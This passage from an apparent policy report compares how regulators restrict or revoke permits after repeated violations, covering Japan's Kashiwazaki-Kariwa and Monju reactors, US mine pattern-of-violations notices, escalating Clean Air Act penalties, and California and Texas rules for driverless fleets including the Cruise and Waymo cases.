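The work took 4,268 person-hours, more than twice the roughly 2,000 the Authority had planned. Inspectors spent 1,576 of those hours watching how people behaved, a method the Authority had not used before. They attended a drill that simulated heavy snow, when false alarms multiply and guards have to stand watch outdoors. They also checked whether fixes for individual alarms had led to fewer alarms.

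In August 2023 TEPCO reported that it had dealt with 15 past changes to security arrangements that staff had not approved at the proper time, but it had not finished four of them. A new monitoring office reporting directly to TEPCO's president found the mistake, and the company completed the work by October. The Authority reasonably counted this in TEPCO's favour, because it was testing whether the company could catch its own errors, but the episode also showed that TEPCO had reported unfinished work as complete.

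On 27 December 2023 the Authority returned the plant to Category 1 and lifted the ban, two years and eight months after imposing it. Its chairman said, "We are only at the starting line", according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The Authority asked TEPCO to keep improving, to check its own work for slackness, and to train successors so that the changes would last when managers changed, according to TEPCO's *2023年12月28日合同会見 所感* (2023). In CNIC's *Operational Ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Lifted* (2023), an anti-nuclear group questioned whether the Authority was fit to make the decision.

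After the ban was lifted, TEPCO also wanted local consent before restarting the plant. Niigata's governor did not give it until November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed the decision in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Dalton (2026), in *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*, reports that operators began starting Unit 6 on 21 January 2026 but stopped within hours because of a control-rod fault, and that the unit entered commercial operation on 16 April.

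### Security failures after the ban

By then TEPCO's security record had worsened again. In November 2025 the Authority disclosed that an employee had begun removing and copying confidential anti-terrorism documents in 2020, according to Jiji Press' *Classified Documents Mishandled at TEPCO N-Plant* (2025). The Authority rated this "white", one step above the mildest grade, and moved the plant to Category 2 in March 2026.

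*柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based on official papers, describes two later cases. In February 2026 a reactor operator used his own ID card to let out a colleague who had left his card behind. The gate should have prevented this, but gates of this type had been failing in the same way since about 2016. The manufacturer had stopped repairing or replacing parts in 2020, and TEPCO had no definite plan to replace the system. In the other case, a clerical error allowed an employee whose security clearance had expired to enter protected areas 15 times. The Authority rated both cases "green", the mildest grade.

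The gates had therefore been unreliable throughout the inspection that cleared the plant. This is uncomfortable because the main finding in 2021 was that security equipment had been left broken for months. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, has contrasted the 2020 case, in which an employee used someone else's card to get in and work, with the 2026 case, in which the two men recognised the breach and reported it at once. He said in November 2026 that he saw no common cause behind the recent cases. The governor of Niigata was less sure, and on 19 November asked TEPCO to look for organisational reasons for the repeated failures.

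The governor's request is the more persuasive response. The men's honesty shows that attitudes have improved, but having no plan to replace an obsolete gate system is a management failure, however well the people at the gate behave. The improved reporting system should have brought this kind of fault to the attention of the company's leaders.

### Monju: an operator the regulator gave up on

Monju, in Fukui Prefecture, was a prototype fast-breeder reactor, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air. A sodium leak and fire shut it down in December 1995, and the operator then tried to conceal video of the damage. It restarted in May 2010, but a fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel that August, and Monju never ran again.

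In November 2012 it emerged that the operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), had missed inspections of nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment. In May 2013 the Nuclear Regulation Authority ordered JAEA to stop preparing for a restart until it rebuilt its maintenance system. JAEA reported progress, but inspectors kept finding new lapses, including errors in how it ranked equipment by importance to safety.

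In November 2015 the Authority concluded that JAEA was not fit to operate Monju. It left the permit in place and recommended that the science minister, who oversaw JAEA, find another operator within about six months or fundamentally rethink the project. The ministry never found one, because no other organisation in Japan had comparable experience of running a sodium-cooled reactor. In December 2016 the government decided to decommission Monju and left JAEA to do the work, which should take about 30 years.

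| | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Monju |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Misused ID card; security equipment broken for months | Nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment with missed inspections |
| Restriction | No fuel movements, from April 2021 | No preparation for restart, from May 2013 |
| Condition for lifting it | Return to Category 1 | A working maintenance system |
| What inspectors found later | Most faults corrected, some of them found by TEPCO itself | New lapses of the same general kind |
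| Result | Ban lifted December 2023; Unit 6 in commercial operation April 2026 | New operator sought November 2015; closure decided December 2016 |

The main difference was how each operator performed while under the ban. By late 2023 TEPCO's staff were finding some of the company's mistakes, while JAEA still depended on inspectors to find its mistakes two and a half years after the order. TEPCO also had more reason to improve, because it stood to earn ¥100 billion a year from two reactors. JAEA was a publicly funded research body with no comparable income at stake. JAEA's task at Monju was harder too, because a maintenance system covers every part of a plant, while security is narrower.

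Monju also shows the limits of replacing the operator. The Authority's judgement was probably right, but the minister could act on it only if a competent successor existed. None did, so the organisation the Authority had judged unfit to run the reactor remained in charge of its spent fuel and sodium.

The weakness at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was that the old record did not count toward the plant's category after the ban ended. When the mishandled documents were discovered, less than two years after the Authority lifted the ban, it placed the plant in Category 2 based on the new "white" finding alone. A regulator could instead keep a closed case on probation for a fixed period, so that a new failure of the same kind would reopen it and trigger a wider inspection. The US regulator already allows itself up to two years of extra oversight after a reactor leaves its equivalent of Category 4, and a probation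 of that length would have covered the documents case. The Authority's latest inspection was still open in November 2026. When it ends, the Authority expects to discuss whether TEPCO's repeated failures are connected.

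## Whether the threat of losing a permit reduces violations

Few operators ever lose a permit, so most of the benefit of the power to take permits away has to come from deterring violations by other operators. Deterrence is hard to measure because a record with no closures could mean that the threat works perfectly and no operator deserves closure, or that operators ignore the threat because the regulator never acts on it.

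US mining has the longest public record of such a threat. A pattern-of-violations notice does not end a mine's right to operate, so the record is only a rough guide to how revocation would affect violations.

### Pattern notices since 1977

By 2010 MSHA had held the power for 32 years and had never enforced a notice. It spent almost 13 of those years writing the rules, proposing one in 1980, withdrawing it in 1985, proposing another in 1989 and finishing it in 1990. For the next 17 years each district office screened mines using its own interpretation of the rules, and most district managers told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that their offices had since destroyed the records. The auditors blamed a lack of leadership and priority under successive administrations.

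Computer screening began in 2007, after fatal accidents at three coal mines the year before. It identified eight mines in its first run and 89 in five runs up to September 2009. A shortage of candidates therefore probably does not explain the earlier absence of notices.

MSHA warned 68 of the 89 mines and dropped the other 21. It dropped ten of them because managers had limited how many mines each office could take on, since monitoring a warned mine took so much staff time. In one round, the limit was one mine per field office and three per district.

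The caps created an accidental test of the warnings. Of the ten mines that avoided a warning because of the caps, eight later had lower rates of serious violations and two had higher rates. MSHA warned 17 mines after its next screening, in October 2010. When it reinspected ten mines early in 2011, only two had higher rates, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Two Coal Mines Receive POV Notices* (2011). The similar results suggest that many of the warned mines would have improved anyway, but they don't prove that the warnings were useless, because the groups are tiny and inspectors had also been visiting the unwarned mines often.

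The two mines that had got worse, Abner Branch Rider in Kentucky and Apache in West Virginia, became the first to face the full effect of a pattern notice in April 2011, a year after the Upper Big Branch explosion. MSHA issued three more notices in October 2013, under its revised rule, and a fourth to the Fork Creek No. 1 mine, which it said had failed to report 239 days of lost-time injuries. In 2014 it screened more than 14,000 mines, identified 12 for review and issued one notice, to a Colorado silver mine (Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues POV Notice to Underground Silver Mine in Colorado* (2014)).

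The next pattern of violations notice went to Morton Salt in December 2022. Atalco received one in July 2023, the ninth since 2010. *No Mine Operators have Pattern of Violations* (gHale, 2026) reported in October 2026 that no mine had met the criteria in the year to 30 September, and that this was the third year in a row without a notice. The screening announced in January 2025 had also found no mine that met the criteria.

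Mines that receive a notice don't necessarily improve quickly. MSHA records show that Abner Branch Rider and Apache each stayed under notice for more than five years. Morton Salt is a more encouraging case. According to the Department of Labor, inspectors cited it for 82 serious violations in the year before its notice, or 11.2 per 100 inspection hours, compared with a national average of 3.2 for underground mines of its type. In the 25 months after the notice, it received 96 withdrawal orders. If each order represents roughly one serious violation, that is about 46 violations a year, a fall of more than 40 percent. In February 2025 inspectors found no serious violations there, and MSHA released the mine from the notice in April.

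Atalco had received 106 orders by January 2025, after 18 months. One inspection announced that month had found 24 serious violations. Neither case isolates the effect of the notice, because MSHA selects mines when their records are unusually bad and inspection hours may have changed afterwards.

### Why no mine now qualifies

Wayne Palmer, who heads MSHA, linked the absence of notices to the industry's injury rate, which he said hit a record low in 2025. The Department of Labor put the rate at 1.74 per 200,000 hours worked, down from 1.82 the year before. The drop suggests that mines have become safer, but the rate also fell between 2021 and 2023, when Morton Salt and Atalco received their notices. The figures depend on operators reporting injuries, which Fork Creek had not done.

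Inspection results show less improvement. Total inspection hours fell by about 18 percent between 2019 and 2025, while serious citations and orders fell by about 21 percent, as calculated from the number of mines, average inspection hours per mine, and number of citations and orders in MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). Inspectors found roughly three serious violations per 100 hours in both years. Much of the fall in serious violations therefore reflects less inspection, partly because there were fewer mines to inspect.

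A drop in average inspection time does not explain why mines stopped qualifying after 2024, though. Inspectors spent an average of 41 hours per mine both in 2023, when Mine No. 39 and Atalco had bad enough records to meet the criteria, and in 2025. They could still have spent less time at the worst mines and more at others. MSHA used to publish monthly results of "impact inspections" at mines with histories of repeated violations, and in October 2024 these inspections found 286 violations at 15 mines. A Department of Labor (2026) list of mining news releases up to July 2026 includes no such results after January 2025. The agency may have stopped the inspections, reduced them or only stopped publicising them.

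The thresholds are probably part of the explanation. The average US mine received about 1.3 serious citations or orders in 2025, so the lower minimum of 50 is about 40 times the average. Only large mines with many inspection hours, or mines with extremely bad records, can reach it. Coal mines received six of the first seven notices, and the number of coal mines fell from 1,158 to 886 between 2019 and 2025, which left fewer candidates.

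Screenings can also miss a mine with many serious citations because of their timing. The latest one covered October to September. If a mine received 45 serious citations between July and September, another 45 between October and December, and none in the other months, it would stay below 50 in both annual periods despite having 90 in six months. MSHA screened twice a year in 2023 and 2024, which made this less likely.

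These explanations can all be partly true, and MSHA could help separate them by publishing how many mines fall just below the minimum. A cluster of mines with 45 to 49 serious citations and few with 50 to 54 would show that operators respond to the threat. Comparing the original citations with the final ones would show whether operators had fewer violations or had persuaded officials to downgrade the citations.

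### The 200 worst mines

MSHA's main evidence that the threat works beyond the few mines that receive notices is a comparison over time. The US Department of Labor reported that serious violations at the 200 mines with the most of them fell by 30 percent between the 2010 and 2014 screenings. By 2016 the fall since 2010 had reached 54 percent (Claims Journal's *MSHA Reports No Mines Eligible for a Pattern of Violations Notice* (2016)). In January 2025 the department reported another fall of 15 percent over two years and credited the screenings.

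If MSHA chose the 200 mines at the start of each period, some improvement was almost inevitable. Among 1,000 mines that all had the same underlying rate of ten serious violations a year, the worst 200 in any one year would average about 14 by chance. The next year the same 200 would average ten, a fall of about 30 percent, even though no mine had become safer. Real mines differ in their underlying rates, so the effect would be smaller, and chance is unlikely to explain most of a 54 percent fall over six years.

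If MSHA drew up a new list each time, this problem does not arise, but the closure of large coal mines could still have reduced the total. Either way, other reforms, including the impact inspections, began after Upper Big Branch, and a comparison over time cannot separate their effect from that of the threatened notice.

### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

Economists have better data on a related question, whether raising penalties for operators with a record of violations reduces violations. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how EPA and the states enforce air-pollution law. EPA can label a plant with severe or repeated violations a high-priority violator, which brings more inspections and higher fines until the plant resolves all its outstanding violations.

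An earlier version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes the method in detail. The quarterly data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013.

| Plant's status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Quarters in which the plant invested in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
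| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The table alone doesn't show that escalation works, since high-priority violators may invest more simply because they have more to fix. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model of each plant's choices. Every quarter, the regulator decides whether to inspect, may find a violation, and may fine the plant or change its status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and status it expects if it doesn't. Investment can fail. One quarter after investing, 49 percent of high-priority violators had returned to compliance and 25 percent were still high-priority violators.

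Blundell and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained when plants had invested, then used them to predict how plants would behave under rules EPA had never tried. If all violators in the same region and industry and with similar potential for harm paid the same fines, with total fines unchanged, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. Keeping damage constant without escalating fines for plants with a worse status would require 519 percent more in fines. In the earlier version of the study, the predicted share of plants with high-priority status rose from 1.3 to 30 percent without escalation. Plants that find pollution control expensive would keep paying a modest fine, because it would no longer rise as their status worsened.

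These predictions depend heavily on how much plants' costs are assumed to differ. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that every plant had the same costs, ending escalation raised predicted damage by only about 21 percent. The version that let costs differ matched plants' repeated investments better, but its estimate of damage was imprecise. The model also gives each plant the average emissions of plants with the same status, so it may overestimate the damage if plants that became high-priority violators under the new rules were cleaner than current high-priority violators.

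In the earlier version, doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced damage by only about 3 percent, which suggests that a further increase adds little once penalties rise steeply. The high-priority label was also a weak incentive. When all plants had the same costs, and apart from the extra fines and inspections the label brought, having it for three months was as costly as a $10,900 fine, while an investment was as costly as a $480,000 fine. A plant would have to keep the label for 11 years before the label alone cost as much as the investment. Delaware's chronic-violator label may be just as weak on its own.

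The study cannot show what the threat of revocation would add, because it covers fines, inspections and status. It also leaves out plants' decisions to close. *Who pays for urban environment management?* (2026), which uses a theoretical model of a government, polluters and the firms that treat their waste, supports the general result but adds no field evidence. In its simulations, low fixed penalties failed to bring all three parties to cooperate, while penalties that adjusted to behaviour succeeded over a wide range of starting levels.

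### Inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested enforcement in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator doubled its inspection rate at one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

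Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they were random. When officials choose where to go, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be the dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant in the experimental group about half as much as one in the comparison group, because the random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

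The experiment is strong evidence on the effect of the extra random visits, because the dirtiest plants were no more likely to be in one group than the other. The advantage of officials' discretion is less certain, because it was estimated with a model. The study did not vary penalties, so it can't show whether a harsher threat would have made the visits more effective. It does show, though, why average inspection hours per US mine are a poor measure of enforcement unless MSHA also publishes the hours it spends at the worst mines.

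### Measuring a threat that regulators rarely carry out

Suppose an operator gains *b* by breaking a rule and loses *g* if the regulator catches and punishes it. An operator that cares only about money will comply if the chance of punishment is at least *b*/*g*. If breaking the rule saves $1 million and closure would cost $100 million, a 1 percent chance is enough. Revocation could therefore deter violations even if regulators rarely used it.

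The danger is that regulators may rely on the size of the penalty and let the chance of punishment fall. In the theoretical model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), raising the penalty does not reduce violations if the regulator cannot commit to keep monitoring. In mining, none of the 89 mines that MSHA identified between 2007 and 2009 faced an enforced notice. After the 2010 screening, two of the 17 warned mines, or about 12 percent, received one. That is a credible threat for a mine already on the list, but the chance is close to zero for a mine far below the thresholds.

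Nine notices are too few to measure the effect reliably by comparing mines that narrowly met the criteria with mines that narrowly missed them. Warnings are easier to study because regulators can issue many more of them. An agency with more chronic violators than its staff can handle could choose by lottery which to warn first, then compare their later records with those of operators still waiting. It should exclude any operator that poses an immediate danger and keep inspecting the rest. Leaving some chronic violators unwarned is uncomfortable, but MSHA did that to ten mines when it capped the numbers. It could not measure what warnings would have achieved there because managers had picked the mines instead of choosing them at random.

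## Driverless vehicles: permits that can be cut back for repeated violations

A driverless taxi company runs hundreds or thousands of cars on the same software. If the software mishandles a situation, any car in the fleet may mishandle it, and a single update can correct them all. A regulator judging repeated violations therefore has to decide whether to treat the fleet as many drivers or one. California has detailed permit rules for these fleets, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a long enough record in several states to test those rules.

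### California's permit rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Before a company can apply to deploy its cars commercially, it must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The deployment permit covers an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, places, speeds and conditions the company has designed its cars to handle. The DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the company to get approval before it adds a new type of road, a new area or different hours.

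The permit does not expire, so there is no renewal at which the DMV would review the company's record. The DMV gets a similar chance only when the company applies to expand, and it can refuse the application if the company has broken the rules or its cars pose an unreasonable risk.

Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a car that had no driver. In 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that an ordinary citation goes on a person's driving licence. Since 1 July, officers have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's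 behaviour looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand sensor data and video. A notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with it.

Section 228.22 of the rules lets the DMV shrink a company's fleet, limit its area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose these restrictions immediately. Most of these restrictions correspond to the ways a company expands, so the DMV can undo one expansion and leave the rest of the service running.

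Under section 228.24, the DMV can suspend or revoke a permit with 30 days' notice for lapsed insurance, misleading information, unanswered requests for data, any breach of the deployment rules, or another good reason to find an unreasonable risk. It can act at once if the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system, or if the cars pose an imminent hazard or are subject to an open federal recall of the system. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing and the DMV has 21 days to hold it. The order stays in force meanwhile. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees, which is a weaker safeguard than Delaware's independent board. Revocation is less final than elsewhere, because the DMV must lift it once satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

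None of these provisions sets a number of notices that triggers a review, or lists repeated traffic violations as a ground for action. *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, by Jacobs, reports that the DMV has said it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer "is unable to remediate the issue". This is a test of inability to comply, and as with other such tests, a company cannot tell how close it is to losing its permit. But a police force that dislikes robotaxis cannot force a sanction just by writing more notices. The DMV could calculate notices per mile, because companies must report each car's mileage every quarter.

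### Cruise: a suspension over one crash

The DMV's best-known suspension involved no pattern of violations. In August 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

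On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging.

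Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the US, and it then recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal vehicle safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing cost and competition, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits.

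The DMV had accepted a smaller fleet in August and could have restricted Cruise again in October, but that would have been hard to justify once it doubted Cruise's account of the crash. The case also shows that a suspension can do lasting damage to a company with high costs and little revenue, even if other problems contribute to its failure.

### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop arm extended. Cameras on the buses of the Austin Independent School District in Texas record drivers who don't. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. In one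 of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta. On 24 November the agency asked Waymo whether the company had stopped as requested and whether it would file a recall, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported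 that the district had cited Waymo 20 times by early December.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicts the movements of other road users. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

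The recall took no cars off the road, because the remedy was the update that Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier. The dates also weaken the district's point about the five violations after the letter, since some of those cars may not have had the update yet. Waymo's assurance was still premature, because on 5 November it had only begun to install the update.

The district recorded two or three more violations after lending Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of testing in early December, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, including four between 11 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

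The last of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, says that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

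The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

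The Austin school district's count of violations rose by five between its November letter and mid-January, a period with only four or five weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, it would have risen by six to eight. If the November update had prevented 90 percent of violations, and the rest had occurred at random, the chance of five or more would have been well under 1 percent. The update therefore did not solve the problem, and may have made little difference.

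The period since March looks much better. The old rate would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school since then. But the lack of citations doesn't prove that there were no incidents. The first passing that Waymo traced to the August software happened on 22 September 2025. The company found it through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

### One driver or a whole fleet?

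A person caught passing school buses 20 times in one term could expect to lose their licence. Clint Crowe, a Georgia legislator, pointed out that driverless cars have no driving licence to suspend, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Comparing Waymo's fleet to one driver is unfair because the fleet drives far more miles than any person, though it is reasonable in that all the cars that passed buses were running the same company's driving system.

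The number of violations alone is not enough to decide whether to cut back a permit. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its school buses, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3 percent of the total. Across the US, drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). A growing fleet would also eventually exceed a fixed limit, even if its driving improved.

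Waymo's violation rate looks worse than that of human drivers, though nobody has good figures for its Austin fleet. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of driverless vehicles for about 30 years, assumes 200 cars in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. An opinion article in School Transportation News, *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, assumes about 100 Waymos, counts 2.1 million other vehicles in the greater Austin area, and puts Waymo's rate at 65 times the human one. Many of those other vehicles may never meet one of the district's buses, and counting them makes human drivers look better.

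Both comparisons are per car, but a robotaxi is on the road most of the day. If it drove four times as far as a private car, Waymo's rate per mile would be about 3 times the human rate using Koopman's figures and 16 times using the article's. A more relevant measure than either is how often a car that meets a stopped school bus fails to stop. Waymo could calculate its own rate from its logs, but the human rate would need a separate survey because the district's cameras are designed to capture the vehicles that fail to stop.

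Another approach is a failed-fix test, which counts violations that occur after the operator has had a chance to correct a fault. About 98 percent of the people ticketed in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. A person who gets a ticket can change their behavior at the next bus. A fleet's 19 tickets may all reflect one software fault, much as ten unguarded belts in a mine may reflect one manager's failure to order guards. Violations that follow the correction are therefore the best evidence about the company.

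| Test | Waymo in Austin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 24 violations, among more than 7,000 | Penalises a fleet for growing |
| Rate per mile | Perhaps 3 to 16 times the human rate | Depends on mileage and fleet size, which are uncertain |
| Failed fix | Failed by mid-December 2025 | A single rare error could count as failure |

The failed-fix test suits Waymo's case best, but the regulator should define failure by the hazard, in this case passing a stopped school bus, rather than by the cause. Otherwise the January incident would count as a new problem because a remote assistant made the mistake, and the company could offer a new explanation after every violation. The regulator should also start counting failures only after the update has reached every car. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed attempts, but they were the same update, so by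 January Waymo had one clear failure.

Even after a correction, a fleet that meets thousands of school buses will eventually pass one illegally. The regulator could therefore ask the company to state in advance the violation rate it expects after the update, and treat the correction as failed only if the actual rate is clearly higher. To discourage companies from delaying the announcement of a correction, the regulator could also set a deadline that runs from the first notice.

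### Safer on average, worse near a bus

Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. It says they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and the cars' fault around school buses caused no collisions. Koopman answers that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in "any specific situation", and that a person could not excuse passing a bus by pointing to an otherwise good record.

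Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different sanctions. If Waymo's figures are right, revoking its permit would send many trips back to human drivers and probably lead to more pedestrian injuries, which is a strong argument against revocation. The same argument is weak against a rule keeping the cars away from stopped school buses, because the rule would sacrifice little of the general safety benefit and would remove the situation in which the cars performed badly.

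The district's proposal was broader than necessary. It would have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, although most of the trips would not have gone near a bus. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled school bus stops at pick-up times, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. The second option would have prevented the January violation, because the car would not have needed the assistant's answer. Waymo should have adopted a measure like this in November, when it did not yet know whether the update worked and the only drawback was some delay for passengers.

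### The freeway ban of November 2026

Four months after the police notices began, California's DMV blocked Waymo from freeways, using reasoning close to a failed-fix test. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem, and it later resumed freeway trips, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

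The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Groveman attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents in May. In explaining the order, the DMV cited the hazard and the failure of earlier corrections, not a number of police notices.

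Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. Chestnut Coal won its case with a similar argument, but its three violations had been unrelated. In a June federal filing, Waymo had described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, so another three cars in November were hard to call isolated. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that road workers are safe, because a car can enter many empty stretches of a closure before it meets a crew.

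The restriction left most of the business running. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo would continue on surface streets, where it runs more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone. The newspaper also found that accidents involving Waymos in the city tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell. Neither figure separates construction zones from other driving, so a regulator using either one alone could have reached the wrong decision about freeways.

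Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order does not apply. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

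The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. The agency has not said how much evidence it wants. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the DMV could measure how often a specialist has to take over at a closure, with little risk to road workers. It could require a set number of closures without a takeover, then allow a small fleet back before the full one.

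### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas did not yet require state authorisation for driverless fleets when Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause, so the state had no authorisation to restrict. A law passed in 2025 now requires commercial operators to obtain one, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles began enforcing it in 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says the agency can restrict or revoke an authorisation, while the police enforce traffic law on the road. Companies self-certify that their cars can obey traffic laws, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*.

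The Texas agency must start proceedings when a vehicle is not in safe condition and its operation "endangers the public". CounselStack's *Sec. 545.459. Enforcement* defines this as operation that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Waymo's school-bus violations injured nobody, and any single illegal passing of a school bus probably would not. If each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury, 24 of them would carry a chance of about 2.4 percent, which is hard to call "likely". The agency could argue for adding up the danger across the fleet and over several years, but the section refers to the operation of a vehicle and does not mention repeated violations. A fleet could therefore keep committing the same dangerous violation without meeting this test until somebody was seriously injured.

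Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have a company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The government can issue compliance notices, impose fines, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Koopman's standard is similar but applies to each situation. If the British principles apply only to a fleet's average, a company with few crashes could meet them even if its cars kept driving into roadworks.

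## Existing powers to stop the deployment of an AI model

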